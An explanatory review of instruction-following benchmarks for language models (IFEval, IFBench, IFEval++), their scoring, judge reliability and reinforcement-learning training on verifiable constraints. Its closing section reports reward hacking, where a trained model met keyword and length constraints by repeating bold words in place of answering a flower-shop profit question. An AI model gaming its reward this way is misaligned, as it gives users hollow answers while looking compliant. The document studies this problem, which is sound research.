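# Following Explicit Constraints: How Language Models Do on Unfamiliar Constraints and Inside Their Own Reasoning

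## What a constraint is and how compliance is measured

A constraint is an explicit requirement on the form or content of a response, added to the task itself. For example, a user might ask a language model whether Prada or Nike is the better brand for sneakers, and require that the whole response be in English capital letters, end with a postscript starting "P.S.", and include the word "sneaker" at least ten times. The task is to judge the two brands, and the three requirements are constraints. A response complies with a constraint if it meets that requirement, regardless of how well it does the task.

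A response can satisfy every constraint without doing the task. One that repeated "THIS SNEAKER IS A SNEAKER" five times and ended with "P.S. SNEAKER" would satisfy all three constraints but give no verdict on either brand. A constraint can also conflict with the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Writing a usable recipe under that rule seems nearly impossible, so a model has to compromise on one or the other.

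### Checking constraints with a program

The sneaker request comes from IFEval, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which is built around verifiable constraints, meaning those a short program can check. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint on features such as length, keywords, letter case and punctuation. Many types have a blank to fill, so "answer with at most N words" gives a different constraint for every N. Each type has its own program, which counts the words or searches for forbidden commas, for example, and returns yes or no.

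Randomly combining constraints and tasks can produce illogical prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in under twenty words. After attaching one to three constraints to each base prompt, Zhou and colleagues therefore had a language model remove the illogical prompts and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Even a simple check can give the wrong result. Suppose the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold. The raw text now has asterisks around the words, so an exact match fails, and IFEval's strict score counts this as a violation. The loose score also tests the response with the asterisks removed, with the first line removed (it may only be "Sure, here it is:"), with the last line removed, and with every combination of these edits. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the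 original, meets the constraint. This can also pass responses that break the constraint. A 320-word response exceeds a 300-word limit, but it passes under the loose score if its first line is 30 words long. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 satisfied every constraint on 77% of IFEval prompts under strict scoring and 79% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, managed 43% and 47%. Leading models now score too high for IFEval to be a useful test of them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected some flawed or ambiguous prompts and then measured 95.9% for GPT-5 under strict scoring, and *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as near perfect on IFEval. Even some models with only two billion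 parameters, which is very small by current standards, score above 80%, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. Researchers still use IFEval's prompts and checkers in other experiments to see how scores change when something else changes.

### Two pass rates

A prompt with several constraints raises the question of what to do with partial success. One answer is the all-constraints pass rate, the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. The other is the per-constraint pass rate, the share of individual constraints met. Write s<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if the response to prompt i meets its j-th constraint and 0 if it does not, and let there be N prompts with m<sub>i</sub> constraints each. Then:

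- all-constraints pass rate = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> Π<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ij</sub>
- per-constraint pass rate = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub>

The upper formula is strict because it multiplies the scores for each constraint, so a single zero makes the whole prompt score zero. If a response to the sneaker request is in capitals and has its postscript but uses "sneaker" only seven times, it meets two of the three constraints. It scores 0 on the all-constraints measure and 0.67 on the per-constraint one.

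If a second prompt has a single constraint and the model meets it, the all-constraints rate over the two prompts is 0.5 and the per-constraint rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Some papers instead compute the fraction of constraints met within each prompt and then average over prompts, which gives 0.83 here. They usually call this soft accuracy. Papers also refer to the all-constraints rate as prompt-level accuracy, hard accuracy or task-level pass rate, and to the per-constraint rate as instruction-level or constraint-level accuracy.

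If a model meets each constraint independently, the gap between its per-constraint rate and its all-constraints rate widens as constraints are added. With a per-constraint rate of 80%, it would meet all three constraints in a set 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, and all ten in a larger set only 11% of the time. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the model instead ignores all three constraints in a fifth of its responses and obeys them all in the rest, both rates are 80%. If it never misses more than one constraint per response, the per-constraint rate can still be 80%, but the all-constraints rate falls to 40%. Readers therefore can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the misses are distributed, and a paper that reports an 80% per-constraint rate may describe a worse model than a paper that reports a 60% all-constraints rate.

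### Programs and judges

No short program can decide whether a poem is funny or whether a summary captures the main points of ten hotel reviews. For such requirements researchers use an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), which reads the request and the response and decides whether the response meets the requirement. Three benchmarks established the practice for constraints:

- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start from a plain request and add one constraint at a time, up to five, with programs checking the closed-ended tasks and GPT-4 judging the open-ended ones.
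- Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, break 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, such as whether each review in a list is just one sentence long, and let GPT-4 answer them.
- Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, present ComplexBench, 1,150 instructions whose constraints may apply together, in sequence or only under a condition, and send each question to a program where one can answer it and to a judge otherwise.

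ComplexBench also tested how much the programs add by comparing automatic verdicts with human ones on whether responses to 200 instructions met each requirement. On questions that a rule can settle, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.0% of the time. When GPT-4 only picked out the relevant passage and a program then applied the rule, agreement rose to 95.4%. GPT-4 alone was weak at counting words and finding keywords, which is a good reason to use a program for anything it can count.

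Judges newer than GPT-4 have a related weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 judge models with carefully checked labels on 842 instructions. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91 at recognising constraints that a response had met but only 0.68 at recognising violations; human annotators scored 0.92 and 0.74. The scores for met constraints are inflated because about three quarters of the constraints in the data were met. A judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85 at recognising them, and several of the open models scored about that. The low scores for violations are more worrying, because a judge that overlooks violations makes the model under test seem more compliant than it is.

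Absolute scores also depend on how lenient the judge is. Xu and colleagues had three judges mark the same responses and found that a model's all-constraints rate varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Comparing models under one judge is therefore much safer than comparing scores from papers that used different judges.

Programs check compliance consistently, but they cover only what they were written to check. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, point out that IFEval's score leaves out the main task, and their own benchmark has a judge check the required content alongside the countable constraints. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how high a model can score without doing the task. It reports that a model with a degenerate strategy scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the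 19.72 of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. Current models score far higher, so such a strategy cannot explain their results. Still, a rise in compliance is not evidence of a better response, and may even come with worse performance on the main task.

### What makes a constraint new

A model might do well on IFEval because it has learned to obey constraints in general, or because its training included the same 25 types. The second explanation is plausible because, as Pyatkin and colleagues note, developers commonly generate training data for this skill, and the report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes building such data from IFEval's own list. Researchers therefore test models on out-of-domain constraints, meaning kinds of constraint absent from the data on which a model was trained or tuned, though "absent" can mean several things.

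A constraint is unfamiliar in the most demanding sense when its type is new to the model. For example, a model trained on word limits and bans on commas may never have seen a rule against using any word twice. IFBench tests models on 58 constraints that they had not been trained on.

A constraint can also combine a known type with new values. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. A change in value that would be trivial for a person can make a model fail. When Dong and colleagues varied the requested length in steps of ten words, the small model Qwen3-8B failed many prompts with a limit of "at most 610" words that it had passed with "at most 600".

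A third possibility is new wording for the same requirement, and a fourth is a new combination of familiar constraints. Combinations can differ in structure as well as in the number of constraints. For example, a user may want a painting described in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it does not, so the model has to work out which constraint applies. In ComplexBench, GPT-4 met 88% of requirements when the constraints simply applied together and 77% when they depended on a condition. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts every requirement in a branch as failed if the model picks the wrong branch.

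Dong and colleagues compared some of these changes by writing nine variants of every IFEval prompt: three with new wording, three with changed values (or a changed task if the constraint had no value), and three with an extra, compatible constraint that wasn't scored. For each kind of change, a model got credit only if it passed the original and all three variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the originals alone, 90.4% with new wording, 88.7% with changed values or tasks, and 86.5% with an added constraint. Some decline is built into this measure, since four prompts give a model four chances to fail. The order of the scores is therefore more informative than the size of the drops, and it suggests that rewording is the mildest of the three changes.

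Outsiders also rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained. A constraint that researchers have just invented is probably new to the model, but they can be sure only if they trained the model themselves.

### Reasoning traces and final answers

When IFEval was published, a model's output was a single piece of text. Many current systems are reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of instructions about the reasoning trace, divides such a model's output into two parts. The reasoning trace is the text between special markers that the model produces at the start and end of its reasoning. The main response is the final answer, which is everything after the trace.

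This split raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether reasoning changes compliance in the final answer. To find out, an experimenter runs a model on the same constrained prompts with and without reasoning and scores only the answers, as *When Thinking Fails* (2025) does with the prompts from IFEval and ComplexBench. A model could reason about sneakers in ordinary lower-case prose for a thousand words and still pass, as long as its answer was in capitals and included the postscript.

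The other question is whether the trace itself complies when the user constrains the reasoning, for example by asking for it to be in French or under 80 words. The checking program then scores only the trace, not the final answer. A model can follow constraints well in its answers and badly in its traces, or the reverse, so some studies measure both. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), for instance, computes a loose per-constraint rate separately for traces and answers.

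The boundary between reasoning and answer is less clear when a model has no built-in trace and the user asks it to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The reasoning then appears in the visible response, where it can break a word limit or use a forbidden comma. One IFEval prompt asks whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers and tells the model to think out loud before choosing one of three fixed replies, so the thinking is part of what the user asked to see. When researchers add step-by-step reasoning to other IFEval prompts, they have to separate it from the answer before running the checker, or they will count words the user never meant to limit.

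## IFBench: 58 constraints that models had not been trained on

In July 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released IFBench to measure how well models follow constraints they have not practised. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people who use language models what constraints they had tried, and wrote others to cover core skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a Python program could easily check. This left 58 types beyond IFEval's 25, in seven categories:

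| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | An emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Words | 13 | Only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | At least N different people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | A given keyword in the N-th sentence |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

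For most prompts, the researchers attached one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose requests that the public version of WildChat leaves out, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code, for example, makes no sense on a request for a summary. Each custom constraint instead comes with its own task, such as listing the start dates of Napoleon's battles in a fixed date format. The test has 300 prompts.

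In the single-turn setting, the model receives the request and its constraints together. In the multi-turn setting, it receives a request, an answer, and then an instruction to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Most published IFBench scores come from the single-turn setting, as do all scores below unless stated otherwise.

### What the programs check

One constraint in the ratio category reads "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences in your response." A program can check this by splitting the response into sentences, counting those that end in a full stop and those that end in a question mark, and testing whether the first number is twice the second. "Nike makes running shoes. Prada makes fashion shoes. Which do you need?" would pass, but adding another statement would make it fail.

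Another constraint is "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter." The program only has to compare each word with the next one, but the model can fail at every pair of neighbouring words, and a 200-word response has 199 pairs. A model that got each pair right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a compliant response only about 14% of the time (0.99<sup>199</sup>). The constraint on prime-numbered word lengths also applies to every word. It permits "the dog ate its bacon" but rules out "a", "with" and "should", so the model has to avoid many of the most common English words.

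Some other checks require a dictionary or a language-processing tool, and these make mistakes. Examples include checking whether a response starts with a verb, or whether its words alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. Pyatkin and colleagues also acknowledge that some constraints may seem contrived, because they included only constraints that a program can verify.

### The gap in 2025

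Leading models that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The eight-billion-parameter version of Ai2's own Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than most, and outscored even the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained specially to follow constraints.

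Chance cannot explain a gap this large. A score of 50% on 300 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.029, or about 3 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but they share only 58 constraint types. If a model either passed or failed all the prompts of a given type, the test would in effect contain 58 observations, and the standard error would be nearly 7 points. The true standard error is probably between 3 and 7 points, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better, especially at following unfamiliar constraints in general.

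### Overfitting or difficulty

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that models have learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint but not constraints in general. They point out that the two benchmarks have the same task and evaluation setup and differ only in their constraints.

However, the constraints differ in difficulty as well as in familiarity. The researchers deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench, so a model that had trained on neither list would probably also do worse on IFBench, even without overfitting.

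The difficulty of a constraint matters a good deal. Before any special training, a version of Tülu 3 passed 45% of IFBench's count constraints and 35% of its format constraints, but only 13% of its sentence constraints and 7% of its words constraints. All four types were supposed to be new to the model, so novelty alone can't explain these differences. The same model passed 69% of IFEval's length constraints, which also involve counting. This is well above its 45% on IFBench's count constraints, as the overfitting account predicts, but the two sets are not equally demanding. IFBench's count category includes requests such as making every N-th word French.

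Results from the multi-turn setting also suggest that novelty is only part of the problem. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn constraints, it scored 45.9% in IFBench's single-turn setting and 71.7% in the multi-turn one. Editing a finished answer was apparently much easier for the model than writing one under a constraint. This evidence is limited, because the two settings use different prompts, and a model trained from the base Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier training as an assistant, scored slightly lower in the multi-turn setting than in the single-turn one (50.0% against 55.8%).

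Before special training, Tülu 3 scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval (81.1% to 74.7%) but lower on IFBench (25.2% to 31.3%). This slightly favours overfitting as an explanation, since models should roughly keep their order if the new constraints are merely harder. However, the IFBench difference is only 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so it may well be due to chance.

A cleaner test would use two lists of constraints on which untrained models score about equally, say 40% on each. Researchers would train one model on each list and test both models on both lists. If each model scored 85% on its own list and stayed near 40% on the other, that would be overfitting, whereas similar gains on both lists would mean the training had taught a general skill. Pyatkin and colleagues ran something close to half of this experiment when they added IFEval's constraint types to a model's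 training data, which raised its IFEval score but affected its IFBench score much less. So at least some of what models learn from IFEval-style training is specific to those types. We can't tell from these results whether overfitting also contributes to the gap for GPT-4.1 or Claude, whose training data is secret, or how much.

### IFEval++: small changes to familiar prompts

Another approach is to change the test while keeping its difficulty roughly the same. Dong and colleagues did this in IFEval++ by grouping each IFEval prompt with the nine variants described earlier. A model that has memorised the original prompts should do noticeably worse on the variants.

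Dong and colleagues tested 46 models and counted how often each passed all ten prompts in a set. GPT-5 did so for 78.4% of the sets, compared with 95.9% on the original prompts alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 27.9% and 61.6%. Drops like these can occur without overfitting, because each set gives a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of the sets, fewer than the 78.4% it actually passed.

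For four models, the researchers also measured how often the model passed when they gave it the same original prompt ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words:

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original and nine variants, all passed | Original prompt ten times, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
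| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% |

Llama lost 21 points on the variants but only 6.5 when given the same prompt repeatedly, so most of its loss came from the changes to the prompt. For the three smaller models, repetition alone accounted for a little over half the loss. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the variants without randomness.

The most direct evidence about memorisation is accuracy on the variants. Dong and colleagues report how often a model passed both prompts in a pair, and its accuracy on the variant must be at least that high. GPT-5 therefore scored at least 93.0% on each kind of variant, at most 2.9 points below its original 95.9%. Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 4.1 points. Even these small losses may be partly due to the variants being harder. In one example, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", and the researchers found in a pilot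 experiment that "around" limits were harder to meet.

Strong models had therefore not simply memorised IFEval's prompts. This is consistent with Pyatkin and colleagues' claim, which is about types of constraint. Every variant in IFEval++ uses one of IFEval's 25 types, so a model that had learned to follow only those types would do well on all the variants.

IFEval++ shows that a familiar constraint can still be hard. Developers have had access to all 25 types of constraint since 2023. Across six strong models, accuracy averaged 99.1% when the constraint was to include a title, but 79.7% when it was to write entirely in capitals. For capitals, the models passed all ten prompts in only 38.7% of the sets. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned which of their tokens, the chunks of text they read and write, contain lower-case letters. If so, more training on IFEval's prompts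 might fix the problem without making models better at following constraints in general.

### Scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen sharply since 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs 294 single-turn questions five times each and reports the all-constraints pass rate under loose scoring. In the results that Ai2 (2026) summarised in May, xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Google's recent Gemini models scored 77% to 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability.

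In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from that index "due to saturation", saying that it no longer distinguished leading models well enough. This is surprising because leading models differed by almost 30 points in the May results. One of the company's staff had also told Ai2 that progress on IFBench was uneven and that new frontier models still did not always do well. The newest models may have caught up by June, or the company may have been mainly concerned that the best scores had stopped rising.

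The best scores have almost stopped rising. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The top score had risen by only 0.4 points since May, although Artificial Analysis says it still runs IFBench on new releases. With 294 questions, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 2 points, so these three models are effectively tied. Asking each question five times reduces the effect of randomness in the responses, but it doesn't make the sample of questions larger.

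Scores might level off at 83% for several reasons. Some of the remaining prompts may be flawed, as some of IFEval's were, or a checker may reject responses that a person would accept. The remaining constraints may also be very hard, or developers may have little interest in them. A list of the prompts that every leading model fails would help to separate these explanations. If those prompts turned out to be ambiguous or their checkers faulty, 83% would be close to the highest score a model could reasonably get.

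### Whether the constraints are still unfamiliar

Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench's prompts, constraints and checking programs public. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the scores, but developers can also train on the test, deliberately or by accident. They could even use the checkers as rewards and generate as many practice prompts as they need. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before IFBench, so its test prompts cannot have been in their training data, but they may be in the training data of later models.

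Developers can also give a model relevant practice without training it on the test itself. Alongside IFBench, the researchers released IFTrain, a list of 29 constraint types for training, which they describe as separate from the test list, but the two lists overlap. Both include, in almost identical words, the requirement that a given keyword be the m-th word of the n-th sentence. Other constraints are similar. IFTrain requires a palindrome, while IFBench requires ten palindromes of at least five characters. IFTrain requires one keyword once and another twice, while IFBench requires four keywords to appear one, two, three and five times. The duplicate is only one of 58 types, so it can't have raised scores by much, but the similar types make it harder to call IFBench fully out-of-domain for a model trained on IFTrain.

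The 2026 scores are consistent with targeted practice. Models from the same developer score alike, and the ranking differs from the ranking on overall capability. The Artificial Analysis employee explained this to Ai2 by saying that most laboratories do not train heavily for complex instruction following, which rarely improves when models are trained on coding or tool use. If that is right, the developers with the highest scores probably did train for it. The scores would look similar whether they used their own constraints, IFTrain, or something much closer to the test.

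Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may be able to follow a constraint but prioritise a useful answer, as with the tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models differ in which they favour, and that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tends to favour the constraint over the request. A preference for useful answers could partly explain the Claude models' scores, though no published experiment has tested this.

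Reusing the constraints with new requests only partly solves the problem. Xu and colleagues did this with 54 of the 58 types. Seven open models scored about half as well as on IFBench and ranked in a similar order, but the new prompts also differed in other ways that made them harder. Evaluators can protect a test better by keeping it private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index to prevent what it called gaming, where developers raise scores by training for the test. To find out whether a model that scores 83% on IFBench can handle unfamiliar constraints, an evaluator would need to test it on a private list of new types about as hard as the original 58 and compare the two scores.

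## Training on constraints: what carries over to new ones

Besides creating IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models to test whether training on some constraints helps models follow others. Their method, IF-RLVR, applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to instruction following. A program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### How IF-RLVR works

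Each training prompt is an ordinary request from the public data used to train Tülu 3, to which the researchers add one to six constraints. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 types and the 29 new types in IFTrain. The new types include putting every word in square brackets, using no full stops, and starting and ending the response with the same word. The researchers use a list of conflicting types to avoid contradictory prompts. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

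With equal weights, a response earns partial credit, one point for each constraint it meets. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later model trained with this recipe, explains that partial credit gives a richer training signal when a prompt has several constraints. Suppose a model meets each of six constraints half the time, independently. It meets all six in one response out of 64 on average, so there is a 78% chance that none of 16 attempts at the prompt meets them all. An all-or-nothing reward would then give all 16 the same score, while partial credit would still score a response that meets four constraints higher than one that meets two.

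### One GRPO update

The learning algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It samples several responses to the same prompt from the current model (16 in most of these runs) and compares each one's reward r<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group. The result is called the advantage:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

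Suppose a prompt has one constraint and 4 of the 16 responses meet it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes tokens in the passing responses more likely and tokens in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and an optional KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

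Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one of the 16 responses passed, its advantage would be +3.87. But if all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO can therefore reinforce only compliance that the model already manages occasionally. Models often have plenty of this. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt and found that the share of prompts with at least one success was over 20% higher than with a single attempt. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) addresses groups in which every response passes or every response fails by, among other changes, sampling responses with different amounts of randomness, and reports better compliance in models with two and three billion parameters.

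### Scores before and after training

The table gives results for three models that had already been trained as assistants and three base models, which had not. The base models have no earlier scores because they lack a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
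| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The introduction gives slightly different ones, partly because it compares the trained model with the finished Tülu 3 instead of the earlier DPO version that training started from.

Training on one set of constraints helps with others, since the gains on IFBench are far too large to be chance. It helps less than it does with the types used in training, removing 59% of Tülu 3's failures on IFEval but 26% on IFBench. The gains on IFBench also varied by constraint type. Tülu 3's pass rate rose from 7% to 48% on words constraints and from 35% to 64% on format constraints, but only from 45% to 53% on count constraints.

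### What the training data needs

Several follow-up experiments changed one property of the training data at a time, mostly starting from the same version of Tülu 3. One varied the number of constraints per prompt and found that training on up to five or six gave better results than training on up to three, although IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. Longer lists may teach a model to reconcile competing demands, but they also give it more practice, since a prompt with six constraints involves six checks. An experiment would have to hold the total number of constraints fixed to separate these explanations.

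In the experiment described earlier, Pyatkin and colleagues added 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, which mainly raised IFEval scores. Every run also included all 29 IFTrain types, so the experiment can't show how much those 29 contributed. Tülu 3's final training stage offers a rough comparison, because it also used reinforcement learning but took its constraints only from IFEval. That stage raised the IFBench score from 25.5% to 28.9%, while IF-RLVR reached 44.6%. The two runs also used different learning algorithms, and some IFTrain types closely resemble IFBench's, so the greater variety of constraints probably explains only part of the difference.

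The range of values used in training constraints also matters. When the training values never overlapped with the test values, as with the sentence limits described earlier, IFEval scores were consistently lower than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the matching range, and often better. This supports training on a wide range of values, but it doesn't show that a model can handle values outside that range.

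IFEval scores fell most when training left out all of the benchmark's length constraints or all of its keyword constraints, but stayed at about 89.7% when it left out those on letter case or format. Practice with other constraints may have taught the model to handle case and format. A simpler explanation is that it had less to learn in those categories. Before training, it already passed 94% of format constraints and 83% of case constraints, compared with 79% for keywords and 69% for length. Case and format also improved least when training included every category.

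### GRPO compared with preference training

A checking program can also produce data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses to constrained prompts from five other models. In each pair, the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. They trained two versions of Tülu 3 with each method on the same 31,751 prompts. One had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, and the other had also been through general preference training with DPO.

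| Starting version | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval, so it was much better at teaching the practised constraints. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 points from one starting point and 1.3 from the other. Each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that GRPO better prepared the model for new constraints.

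The choice of data may matter more. GRPO from the DPO version reached 30.6% on IFBench in the controlled comparison but 44.6% in the main results. To build pairs for the comparison, the researchers could keep only prompts for which some model had met every constraint, and these were mostly easy. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. Other settings may have differed too, but the gap fits the finding that training on longer lists of constraints works better. GRPO can also train on prompts for which no one has found a fully compliant response, an advantage that the controlled comparison removes.

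### Starting from a base model

The highest IFBench scores in the main results came from training that started from base models. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model underlying Tülu 3 8B, reached 54.1% after training, almost 10 points above the trained Tülu 3. Starting from the base model also raised the score by 8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 points for OLMo 2. These runs used a template with an instruction to reason between special markers before answering, and Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves generalisation.

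The comparison changes too many things at once to firmly support that conclusion. The base models could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup, and their training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also lacked the habits learned from earlier assistant training. A fair test would train the same starting model with and without the reasoning template, under the same token limit.

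In another of the paper's experiments, a model reached a similar score without the reasoning template. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on single-turn IFBench after training on single-turn prompts, 34.7% after training on multi-turn prompts, and 54.8% after training on a mixture of the two. More varied training therefore raised the score about as much as all the differences that set the base-model runs apart.

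Those runs also did not produce usable assistants. The trained Qwen2.5 base model scored 15.3% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. The researchers attribute these low scores to the lack of assistant training.

### When compliance replaces the answer

IF-RLVR rewards a model only for meeting the constraints, so it can teach the model to neglect the task. In one example, the user asks which price cut maximises profit for a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and sells 25 more pots for every 1-yuan cut. The response must also contain "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, highlight at least six sections and run to at least 972 words.

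The question takes a few lines to answer. Profit after a cut of x yuan is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6. The trained model instead printed the five required words in bold over and over, which satisfies every constraint if they are repeated often enough. Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimisation, because the model was optimised for the reward past the point where the reward reflects what the user wants.

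GPT-4.1 scored how well responses answered each request with its constraints removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, the model's responses scored lower after IF-RLVR than before. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points, so IF-RLVR mainly harmed the quality of open-ended answers.

As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model, trained separately to score the general quality of responses. If a response earns a positive constraint reward V, the combined reward is V + 1 when its quality score is above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. A response that meets no constraints gets no bonus, whatever its quality score.

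This run used eight responses per prompt. Suppose one response gives a good answer and meets the prompt's single constraint, one meets it by repeating keywords, and six fail. Under the original reward, both passing responses get an advantage of +1.73. Under the combined reward, the good response earns 2, the keyword response 0.5 and the failures 0, so their advantages become +2.56, +0.28 and −0.47. Training still reinforces the keyword response, though much less, because it scores higher than the failures. Its advantage turns negative only when the group's average reward exceeds 0.5, for example if two of the eight responses give good answers and meet the constraint.

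After 1,100 training steps with the combined reward, Tülu 3 scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to where it began. Its IFEval score reached 86.1%, but its IFBench score reached only 30%, a gain less than a quarter as large as the one from the constraint reward alone. Differences in training length may explain some of this gap, but it still raises the possibility that much of the constraint reward's progress on unfamiliar constraints came from neglecting the quality of the answer.

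Results from Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) strengthen that suspicion. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, they trained Tülu 3 and two Qwen3 models on the released data, running each Qwen3 model with and without built-in thinking. Across these five setups, IF-RLVR raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's average rating of answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model complied only after training, and by 1.26 points even where it had already complied before. Constraints in the words category had the largest drop in quality and the largest rise in compliance, and answers to them became much shorter. Tülu 3 had also improved most in this category in the original experiments.

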